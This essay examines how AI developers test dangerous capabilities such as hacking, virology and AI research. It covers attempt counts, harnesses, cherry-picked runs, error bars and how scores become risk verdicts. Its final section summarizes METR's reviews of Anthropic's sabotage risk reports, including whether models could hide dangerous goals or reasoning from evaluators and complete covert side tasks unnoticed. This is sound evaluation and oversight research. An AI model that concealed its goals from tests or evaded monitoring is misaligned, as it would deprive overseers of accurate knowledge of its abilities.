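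This formula works for a single task but can be badly wrong when applied to an average. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others also averages 10%, but it still scores 10% after ten tries. Real models fall between these two cases. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% in four. If every task had been equally hard, the formula would have predicted 96% in four attempts. Readers therefore can't calculate a ten-attempt score from a published one-attempt score, and the developer has to run the extra attempts.

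### Choosing the number of attempts for a danger claim

As with the virus test, extra attempts help only an attacker who can recognize a success. The right *k* also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone trying to crash a program on their own computer finds out at once whether an attempt worked, and can try again using only more computing time. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 95% after 300 attempts, so a test of this ability should allow many attempts. An intruder in a closely watched company network, however, may get only one try before the defenders notice.

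Correct answers are harder to identify in biology than in hacking. An amateur with ten different laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may have to spend weeks trying each, so the average score is a better measure of the danger than the best of ten. AI research is closer to hacking, because staff can measure which version of a training program runs fastest and discard the rest.

AI Lab Watch quotes a different reason Anthropic once gave for using ten attempts. Anthropic planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved to a much higher one easily. This reasoning doesn't depend on an attacker trying repeatedly, so it applies even to tasks where nobody could pick out the right answer. A slightly better model, or the same one after some extra training, might get it right most of the time.

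A customer who asks a question usually wants one good answer, so a single attempt is often the fairest basis for a launch claim. For many dangers, the fairest number of attempts (*k*) is larger. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet tests instead used more attempts for launch claims than for danger claims.

### Three reruns and what they prove

AI Lab Watch collected three cases in which changing the method greatly raised a danger score. The models are long out of date, and the cases are weaker evidence of asymmetric elicitation than they first appear, but they show how much a low score can depend on the tester.

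Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, reran hacking tests from Meta's benchmark *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) and raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 100%. Meta had given the model a program's source code and asked for one input that would exploit it, with no room to reason in writing. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt, and their software checked each solution automatically.

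They also repeated Meta's version of the test many times, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of extra attempts. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the buffer overflow tests, where the model has to exploit a common kind of memory error:

| Method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

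One attempt with tools scored far higher than 20 without them. The successes in the first row were only partial solutions, so Glazunov and Brand expected that method to level off at around 0.50 however many times they repeated it. Wording also affected the scores. With tools and 20 attempts, Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26, then 0.72 after the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

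More effort didn't always give a more accurate score. On a second set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with tools and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some tasks had an unintended easy solution, and after they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

Meta had concluded from the low scores that language models weren't likely to disrupt hacking in their current state. This may well have been true, and Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they would make much difference to professional researchers. But Meta's test couldn't support the conclusion, because a much more capable model would also have scored low on it. Meta's test isn't a clear example of asymmetric elicitation, though, because Meta gave the same weak test to other companies' models and had no launch claim to make for GPT-4 Turbo.

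The second case involves RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which matching a reference solution earns a score of 1. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the new model scored 0.24 on part of the test and its predecessor scored 0.21. According to AI Lab Watch, METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same part. METR's score for the predecessor was therefore 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

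Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. AI Lab Watch suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but says there may be a good reason for the difference and mainly wants the company to explain it. The figures show that the model could perform much better under different settings, but not which setting was responsible. RE-Bench can no longer offer much reassurance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles METR's later runs under pass-or-fail scoring, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds in about 97% of them.

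In the third case, AI Lab Watch reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, counting one attempt, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 using several attempts. If the score were a simple solve rate and the tasks were equally hard, eight attempts would be enough to produce the whole increase. The model hadn't changed, and neither number was false, but someone who saw only the first would have thought the model was far from useful for AI research.

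### GPT-6 Astra's launch post and system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a launch post and a system card, so readers can compare the test settings behind its launch claims and its danger claims. OpenAI explains below the score tables in the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that each score is "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result at any reasoning level. In the system card, it calls its danger test results a lower bound, as it did for earlier models.

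| Setting | Launch post | Danger tests in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Best result at any level | "Ultra" for attacks on real software |
| Attempts | One in the SRE-Bench table; four also given in the text | Five on ExploitBench; one and four on SRE-Bench |
| Harness | OpenAI's own on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's Codex, with up to 64 helper agents, for attacks on real software; no extra-computing harness for the scored solutions on MLE-Bench |
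| Time | No six-hour limit on ExploitGym | No time limit on ExploitGym; limit cut from ten hours to five on PostTrainBench |
| Safeguards | Off for the main hacking benchmarks | Off for those benchmarks; separate adjustments for refusals in biology |

In hacking, the danger tests were at least as demanding as the launch tests. OpenAI reported many of the same scores in both documents. Its launch table used Astra's one-attempt score on SRE-Bench, 88.0%, rather than its four-attempt score of 99.2%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks on known flaws, OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts took complete control of the target program.

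The system card also describes tests that went well beyond these benchmarks, in which OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra broke into an incomplete build of the browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. It defeated the operating system within 12 hours. The experts who supervised these tests weren't allowed to suggest ideas, so even these results may understate what a skilled hacker could do with the model's help.

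A high hacking score is alarming, but security companies will also pay for a model that can find flaws, so OpenAI had a reason to test that ability thoroughly. Readers should expect less effort in areas where a high score wouldn't help sell the model.

OpenAI's tests of whether Astra could speed up AI research were less demanding. In PostTrainBench, a model is given some computing power and has to improve a smaller AI model. OpenAI used a "Lite" version with 12 of the original combinations of model and task, and halved the time limit. For MLE-Bench Revised, a set of machine-learning competitions, it used a harness with extra computing power to produce a range of strong reference solutions, then ranked solutions made without that harness against them. This is a reasonable way to build a scale, but the score measures performance with the weaker setup even though OpenAI had a stronger one.

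OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking but not its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A lower bound on capability is enough to support the first conclusion, since a model that breaks into a hardened browser under imperfect conditions can certainly do it, but not the second, because a model that falls short in five hours might succeed in ten. OpenAI disclosed the shorter limit, and nothing in the card suggests that the full ten hours would have changed its conclusion. Still, the weakest settings were used in the self-improvement assessment, where weak settings can most distort the conclusion.

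Some settings can't be compared at all. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that the card gave barely any details about an internal test of how often Astra makes things up, not even the number of questions.

### How much a harness can hide

The clearest measurement of how settings affect Astra's performance comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to danger. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, got the same score with OpenAI's preferred settings but only 62.7% with its own standard harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

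In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condensed long conversations instead of dropping the early parts. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run in the stronger harness also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

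"Maximum at any effort" is a minor advantage on this test. The choice of effort level moved Astra's score by about three points in the better harness, while the choice of harness moved the best score by 37 points.

It also distorted the comparison with the previous model. OpenAI's launch table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% next to Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in which the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A footnote to the launch table mentions Astra's harness but not that Sol ran in a different one. In the standard harness, Astra still scored far higher than Sol, at 62.7% compared with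 7.8%.

According to OpenAI's account of the July experiment, Sol's poor performance at simple games puzzled the company's researchers because it had solved open problems in mathematics. They read through its attempts and found that the harness was discarding its reasoning after every move. A low score on a danger test, such as one about viruses, is much less likely to puzzle anyone because it's the result everyone was hoping for, so the same fault could go unnoticed for years.

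Limits on test length can have the same effect. Sol scored 5.5% on a version of ExploitBench built from recent flaws, but OpenAI noted that this was an artifact of a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%. OpenAI put the lower score in its launch table, where it makes Astra's 39.0% look like a sevenfold improvement rather than a threefold one. The higher score is a better measure of how dangerous Sol was, although OpenAI told Forlini that that score reflected a reasoning level that wasn't on sale.

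### Whether danger tests are already the stronger ones

Developers can fairly answer the charge of asymmetric elicitation by pointing out that danger tests often remove the safeguards that customers face. Astra's biology results show how much this can matter. Astra scored 63.33% on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it refused many questions. When OpenAI counted all the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90.00%. That is the highest score Astra could have reached through extra attempts or tools on the refused questions.

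Counting refusals as correct does not adjust for questions that the model tried to answer and got wrong, where better tools might help. On a test about fixing published laboratory protocols, this adjustment raised Astra's score only from 41.36% to 45.37%, still below the 54% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Most of the remaining gap comes from wrong answers. The result does not show whether Astra would also have fallen short with several attempts or more elaborate software.

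Removing refusals doesn't always raise a score. For its most advanced biology tests, OpenAI also used a helpful-only version of Astra. On a test of how mutations affect a human protein, that version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40. OpenAI sensibly reported the higher figure. A developer that tested only the helpful-only version, assuming it was the more dangerous one, would have got the lower score.

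The other common defence is that scores are comparable only if the settings stay fixed. If a company gives its new model better tools and twice as much time, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness for this reason, and developers would be wrong to abandon fixed settings altogether.

But a danger claim is mainly about whether this model can do something harmful, not how it compares with last year's model, and an attacker won't keep to last year's settings. Developers also change their methods when they see a reason to. For Astra's card, OpenAI adjusted the scoring of ExploitBench and updated the software that runs it, which it said raised scores slightly. It also improved the grading of another hacking test after finding that the public version was unreliable. Both changes seem justified, but they make it harder to argue that the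 need for comparable results rules out a longer time limit on other tests.

ARC Prize has decided to publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses from now on. Developers could do the same for danger tests, using the fixed settings to show progress and the strongest ones to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The second run isn't always expensive, as the cheaper 99.9% score shows, and it matters most when the first result is reassuring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and further ones for hacking and manipulation, so readers at least know where to look for the settings. OpenAI could start with PostTrainBench by giving Astra the full ten hours on the same 12 tasks and reporting whether its score went up.

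## Choosing runs, metrics and settings after seeing results

If OpenAI gave Astra the full ten hours on PostTrainBench, it would have two scores for the same ability and would have to choose which to feature in the card. Developers make many decisions like this, often while they can see the scores. Using this analytic flexibility isn't fraud, because nobody invents a number, and a careful scientist might defend each choice. But the published score is still biased if staff kept making changes until they saw a result they liked.

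*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one. This isn't necessarily misconduct, since researchers have to develop prompts somehow. But readers should know about the other fourteen, because the researcher may have chosen the final prompt because it gave the expected answer.

### Seven choices in one test

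| Choice | A fair reason to change it | How the change can bias the score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A newer one is closer to the release | Staff stop looking once a checkpoint scores well |
| Prompt | The old wording confused the model | Staff fix the wording only after a disappointing score |
| Number of runs | The first runs disagreed | Staff stop when the average looks right |
| Grader | It misjudged some answers | Staff recheck only the answers that hurt |
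| Answer format | The old format was too easy | Staff keep whichever format looks better |
| Exclusions | Some questions were ambiguous | Staff look for faults only in questions with unwelcome answers |
| Aggregate | An average hides useful detail | Staff pick the most flattering statistic |

Seven choices with two options each would allow 128 versions of the same test. To measure how much such choices affect results, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as independent confirmation.

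The method of combining results from repeated runs can change a score greatly, even when every reported figure is accurate. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran a coding model called DeepSWE-preview ten times on the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per run. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts was 52.9%, and its chance of solving it all five times was 15.5%.

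Developers can also choose how to test for statistical significance. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan discussed OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, which split the work into five stages. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task, and that adding them together gave a statistically significant benefit for people with some expertise. OpenAI treated them as five separate tests, applied a standard correction that made each result harder to call significant, and reported no significant effect. The correction reduces the risk of claiming an effect that isn't real, but it can also make a model look safer by causing researchers to miss a real one, which may be the worse mistake in a danger test. Chan doesn't show that OpenAI chose the correction after seeing the results.

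There is some evidence that published scores tend to come from favorable prompts. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They ran each model on 11 datasets with about 40 reasonable prompts per dataset. Most of the models had published scores above the median for those prompts, although some were unusually low. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and its rivals kept their default ones.

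Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that a developer can unintentionally produce this pattern by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. The pattern is consistent with selection after seeing scores but doesn't prove it, because a developer's own prompt may simply suit its model better than the study's prompts, which other language models wrote.

### How much the best run flatters a model

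The effect of choosing a run is easier to calculate. Suppose a model's scores on repeated runs follow a bell curve around its true average, with standard deviation *σ*. The best of *k* independent runs will, on average, be *c* × *σ* above the true average, where *c* depends only on *k*. *c* is about 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

If *σ* is 2 points, the best of five runs averages about 2.3 points above the true score, and the worst about 2.3 points below it. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore publish scores almost 5 points apart if one reported its best run and the other its worst.

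A developer can make a launch claim about coding or mathematics look stronger by reporting the model's best run. The same is true of a safety claim based on how often the model refuses harmful requests, but a claim that the model can't help build a weapon looks stronger if the developer reports the worst run.

These differences matter most near a threshold. Suppose experts score 55% on a test of a dangerous capability and the model's true average is 56%. With the same 2-point standard deviation, a single run scores below the experts about 31% of the time. In a set of five runs, at least one scores below them about 84% of the time, so a developer that wanted to report "below expert level" would usually have a run to support it.

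Staff can bias a test result with a single rerun. Suppose they rerun a danger test only when the first score is higher than they expected, and then keep the second score. If their expectations are accurate, this lowers the reported score by an average of 0.8 points.

A 2-point standard deviation is a little high for a test with 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (the amount of deliberate randomness in a model's answers) ten times each, and found standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the variation. Scores generally vary more on shorter tests, and many danger tests have far fewer than 500 questions.

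Companies often promote differences of this size when they launch a model. If two models are equally good and each one's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the newer one will lead by at least 2 points in a single-run comparison about one time in six. Chan found a similar problem with prompts in OpenAI's GPT-4o launch. The model scored 88.7% on a general knowledge test when it reasoned step by step and 87.2% under the method used for its competitors. Its lead over Claude 3 Opus was 1.9 points by the first figure and 0.4 by the second. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's method but was less clear that the other models' scores came from a different one.

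Reporting the best result can also be the cautious choice. For o3's hacking tests, OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each challenge and reported its success within 12 attempts, using what its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* calls "the best set of rollouts". This would tend to make the model look more dangerous, and overstating danger is a safer error than understating it.

### One virology test in two formats

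The same system card illustrates how much the answer format can matter. OpenAI tested o3 on 350 questions from an early version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and disclosed that it used a format in which the model picks a single answer. All the models tested, including the much older GPT-4o, scored above the average human baseline of 40%.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares these results with SecureBio's later tests. Those tests used a harder format in which a model must select all the correct answers.

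| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, as OpenAI reported it | 59% | 59% |
| All correct answers, as SecureBio later tested it | 35% | 44% |

o3 seemed no better than o1 at virology in OpenAI's test format, but it was clearly better in SecureBio's. Reed and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's test, the easier of the two, may have been saturated. Sampling error may also have hidden a small improvement, since a score of 59% on 350 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way.

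The harder format magnifies small differences. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges about 81% of statements correctly will get all five right 35% of the time, and one that judges about 85% correctly will do so 44% of the time. A 4-point improvement in judging statements becomes a 9-point improvement in the score. This makes the harder format more useful for detecting progress, though not necessarily a more accurate measure.

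SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI can't have rejected it in order to hide o3's progress. The question sets also differed slightly. Both models scored well above the human baseline, so the easier format didn't hide their general ability. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might make the two models look alike, as clearly as it explained its change to the laboratory protocol test in the same card.

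OpenAI has since switched to the harder "multi-select" version of the virology test, which it used in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) for a model that supports biology research. This was the only one of the card's biological and chemical danger tests on which the specialized model did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported the exception and explained that it hadn't specifically trained the model on virology.

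### Testing whether a lucky setting works again

P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until its result counts as statistically significant. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) studies this problem in research that uses language models to label data. These models are measurement tools, not the systems being tested, but a developer that uses one model to grade another's answers has a similar problem.

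The researchers chose two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, a model judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the second, it compared two days from a person's food diary and picked the one with fewer calories. It did this for 100 pairs, in which the second day wasn't lower in calories on average. The researchers tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness settings and whether the model received items one at a time or in batches. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

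Thomas and colleagues first tested 14 existing models. They publicly registered their plan on March 25, 2026, then tested six models released after that date. Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 false effects in the review task disappeared when the same configuration was run on the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the diet task. The main preregistered test used Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after registration. Of the seven configurations that had produced false effects on the previous model, six did not produce them on Grok 4.20.

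Some settings changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 11 to 13% when it received them in batches of ten. Anyone who wanted to report a higher rate of AI-written reviews could have chosen batches and justified this as a way to save money.

The diet results are weaker than they look. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that with 100 pairs, a result has to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two results did. A fair coin would come up heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, so many of the false effects may have been luck. If all of them were, about 69% should disappear on the next model, close to the 73% that did. The study therefore can't establish how far a prompt that exploits one model's quirks would fail on another, but it does show that a fresh test catches many favourable results,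 whether they came from luck or from a model's quirks.

A developer needs to evaluate its own model, so it can't wait for somebody else's next one. It can still apply the idea by choosing the prompt, format and grader using its previous model, then keeping those settings for the new one.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also run many variants of a model and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard didn't require companies to publish scores for variants they didn't release. Willison already knew that companies previewed models this way but was surprised by the scale.

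Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to the leaderboard to see how much luck could affect scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. Several authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and submits its own models to the leaderboard.

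LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the original simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the gain fades as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and said that any company could test private variants under a policy public since March 2024.

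The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, distinguishes between choosing a variant that is better and choosing one that scored higher by luck. It argues that one purpose of a leaderboard is to help a company find its best model. The best-of-several calculation roughly estimates how much luck alone could add to a score. The identical copies had 95% margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best score among 27 identical models would then be a little over 20 points too high on average. That is more than LMArena's estimate, which assumes more votes, but much less than 50 or 100.

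LMArena is right that its leaderboard can correct a lucky score, because people keep voting. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to label its score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would keep every submitted variant's score public and limit companies to testing perhaps three at a time. Publishing every score would also show readers how many variants a company had tried, which a provisional label doesn't.

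A system card receives no new votes that could correct its scores. Suppose that a developer tests five equally dangerous candidate models once each and releases the one with the lowest score. Preferring the safest-looking candidate is sensible, but its score will be about 2.3 points too low on average if the random error in each test has a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer can fix this by testing the chosen candidate again and reporting the new score.

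### Error bars, complete runs and alternative settings

Error bars show how much a score might vary by chance. The invented company's five virus-test runs, which averaged 52%, have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 48% to 56%, which includes the virologists' 55%, so the company couldn't confidently say from these runs whether its model scored higher or lower than the virologists.

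Developers use error bars inconsistently. Reed and colleagues found that Google gave labelled confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the virology test but left out the human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline for o3 and Claude Opus 4 but not labelled intervals. OpenAI prints 95% intervals for some of GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests. It also describes the model's worse result on hateful image requests as not statistically significant. In the same sentence, OpenAI says that performance on the image tests generally improved, but doesn't say whether the improvements were significant.

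Error bars can also be too narrow. For o3, OpenAI calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each problem. It warned that this captures randomness in the answers but not all the variation between problems, and that it works poorly when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Many reassuring scores on tests of dangerous capabilities come from problems that the model fails in every attempt. If it fails all four attempts at a problem, every resample also contains four failures, so the method shows no uncertainty for that problem.

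Error bars don't correct for choosing a run after seeing its result. A normal 95% interval contains the true average 95% of the time when it is drawn around a single run, but only about 88% of the time around the best of five runs and about half the time around the best of 27. Readers therefore need every run, or at least the number of runs, the average and the spread, along with the reason for excluding any run. For example, in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can use business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best run of 0.80, but the Qwen model couldn't reproduce its best result reliably.

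Each run costs money, so developers should choose the number of runs based on the size of the difference they want to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating this number with a power analysis. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, a developer needs about nine runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 35. For an expensive test, it may be more sensible to do three runs and acknowledge that three are too few to reliably detect a small difference.

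Developers need to report scores under alternative settings when the prompt or answer format may be responsible for a result, because averaging more runs doesn't address that problem. SecureBio did this in a footnote for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main results used OpenAI's Codex harness, and the footnote gave scores without it, including about 54% on the virology test. SecureBio also had access to several checkpoints and said that it was reporting results for the one identified to it as representative of the launch version. Many academic papers don't disclose even basic settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on.

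Developers sometimes have good reason to change a test after publishing its results. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it added a note to the main text of the Astra card and reported the model's results on the updated tests in an appendix. Readers could then see the effect of the change without relying on OpenAI's judgement about which version was better.

A developer could also choose the alternative settings because they agree with its preferred result, as with the three agreeing models in Vaccaro's example. It can avoid this by listing the settings before it tests the new model, which is a small form of preregistration. For the virus test, the company could commit to five runs in each of two answer formats, with and without a literature search. It would then publish all 20 scores, including the 57% from a badly configured tool, with the corrected run beside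 it.

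## How reports get from test scores to a verdict on risk

Readers need both the test scores and the rule that connects them to the verdict on risk, but developers often leave out the rule. Even if the company published all 20 scores from its virus test, readers couldn't tell from them what it concluded. Suppose the model averages 52% in one setting and 61% in another, while the virologists got 55%. The company could call the model low-risk or say it needs strict safeguards, and either verdict would be consistent with the scores.

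### What a score can rule in or out

A rule-out result, like the low LAB-Bench scores that Anthropic once relied on, suggests that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A rule-in result shows that it probably has one. Many tests can provide only one of these. AI Lab Watch quotes Anthropic's 2025 explanation of this limit for a set of hacking challenges. A model that failed them was unlikely to run attacks alone or give experts meaningful help. Consistent success was only a minimum requirement for such help, because real systems are more complex and resist repeated intrusions.

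Suppose that one in five models like this one is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models would beat the virologists on the virus test. Suppose also that 60% of harmless models would beat them, because they can explain the theory even though they can't guide anyone through the work. If the model loses to the virologists, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 3%. If it beats them, the chance rises only to about 28%. A developer whose model loses can reasonably rely on the test. If the model wins, the developer needs other evidence before calling it safe, and has to say what that evidence is.

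A falsification condition is a result that would make the developer abandon its conclusion. For example, the developer could write that it will stop claiming the model is safe without safeguards if the model's average score beats the virologists' in any setting. Without such a condition, readers can't tell whether a different score would have changed the verdict.

### Stein-Perlman's argument

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' safety claims. According to Stein-Perlman, the companies call their models safe because of their results on dangerous capability evaluations, but many of those results seem to show strong capabilities, and the companies seldom explain why such results are compatible with safety or what would change their minds. Stein-Perlman also argued that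 weak elicitation makes the models' reported abilities lower than their true ones.

The companies mostly relied on tests. OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its High threshold. The argument applies to Claude Sonnet 4 but not to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic accepted might be dangerous.

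OpenAI's o3 is the best example of strong results. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It said one was close to saturation, and o3 matched or substantially beat the human experts on the other three. On hacking, OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, but its Deep Research tool had solved 70% of them without internet access. Stein-Perlman accepts, however, that Google's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety.

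A model that beats experts on a written test isn't necessarily dangerous, though. On the virology test in the o3 card, the much older GPT-4o also beat the human baseline. Either GPT-4o was dangerous too, or a score above that baseline is weak evidence of danger. OpenAI may well have believed the second, but it didn't explain this. Stein-Perlman claims only that o3's scores seem to suggest dangerous abilities and certainly don't rule them out.

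The premise about missing explanations is the strongest, and Sonnet 4 illustrates it. Anthropic printed thresholds beside many of the model's biology scores but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on. Stein-Perlman considered two of the thresholds absurd. Anthropic also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Opus 4 might have been far above the danger level, so a weaker model could be above it too.

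If elicitation was also poor, the reassuring verdicts had even less support. But a verdict can be true even when the report doesn't support it, and Stein-Perlman accepts that this was the case with Meta's hacking tests.

OpenAI has since published more of its decision rules. The GPT-5.5 card gives the size of improvement on a biochemistry test that would trigger further investigation, and the GPT-6 Astra card gives a warning level for a test on laboratory protocols. Readers can see from these figures which results would concern OpenAI, but a single warning doesn't settle the overall verdict. Astra's attack on a hardened browser was a rule-in result, so it could settle OpenAI's verdict on hacking by itself.

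### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic went further and began to write out whole arguments. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company might later face under its own policy. METR has reviewed that report and four later reports or sections of reports.

| Review | Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view |
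|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk very low but not fully negligible | Agreed, with doubts about some of the reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Risk very low but not negligible | Agreed, partly because of the model's record in public use |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Risk very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
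| October 2026 | Misalignment in models as of July 2026 | Risk low | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of July 2026 | Risk low, early warning threshold not crossed | Agreed that risk was low, but thought the threshold might have been crossed |

METR agreed with the bottom line every time, but often for reasons other than the ones Anthropic gave.

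In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR fully agreed only about the unreliability. It thought training could have taught the model not to write down bad intentions, in which case their absence from its written reasoning would prove little.

Private material mattered here. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. After several rounds of revision, METR's list of significant issues fell from six to three. METR also interviewed one employee to check the company's private answers and found no substantial inconsistencies, but it couldn't directly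 verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4.

METR asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

The same problem came up in the review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomy was a small survey of its own staff. Anthropic also never said how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before the company would suspect it of having coherent dangerous goals. METR said it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests.

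Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's review of the risk report. Its private account of a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking led METR to downgrade one objection from significant to minor, even though the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. These problems had probably inflated the model's score, so METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Someone who read only the risk report wouldn't have known about either exchange.

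Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the report on March 3. METR reviewed it too, but recommended its review of the original version. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That track record is good evidence for a reviewer in March, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when deciding whether to release the model.

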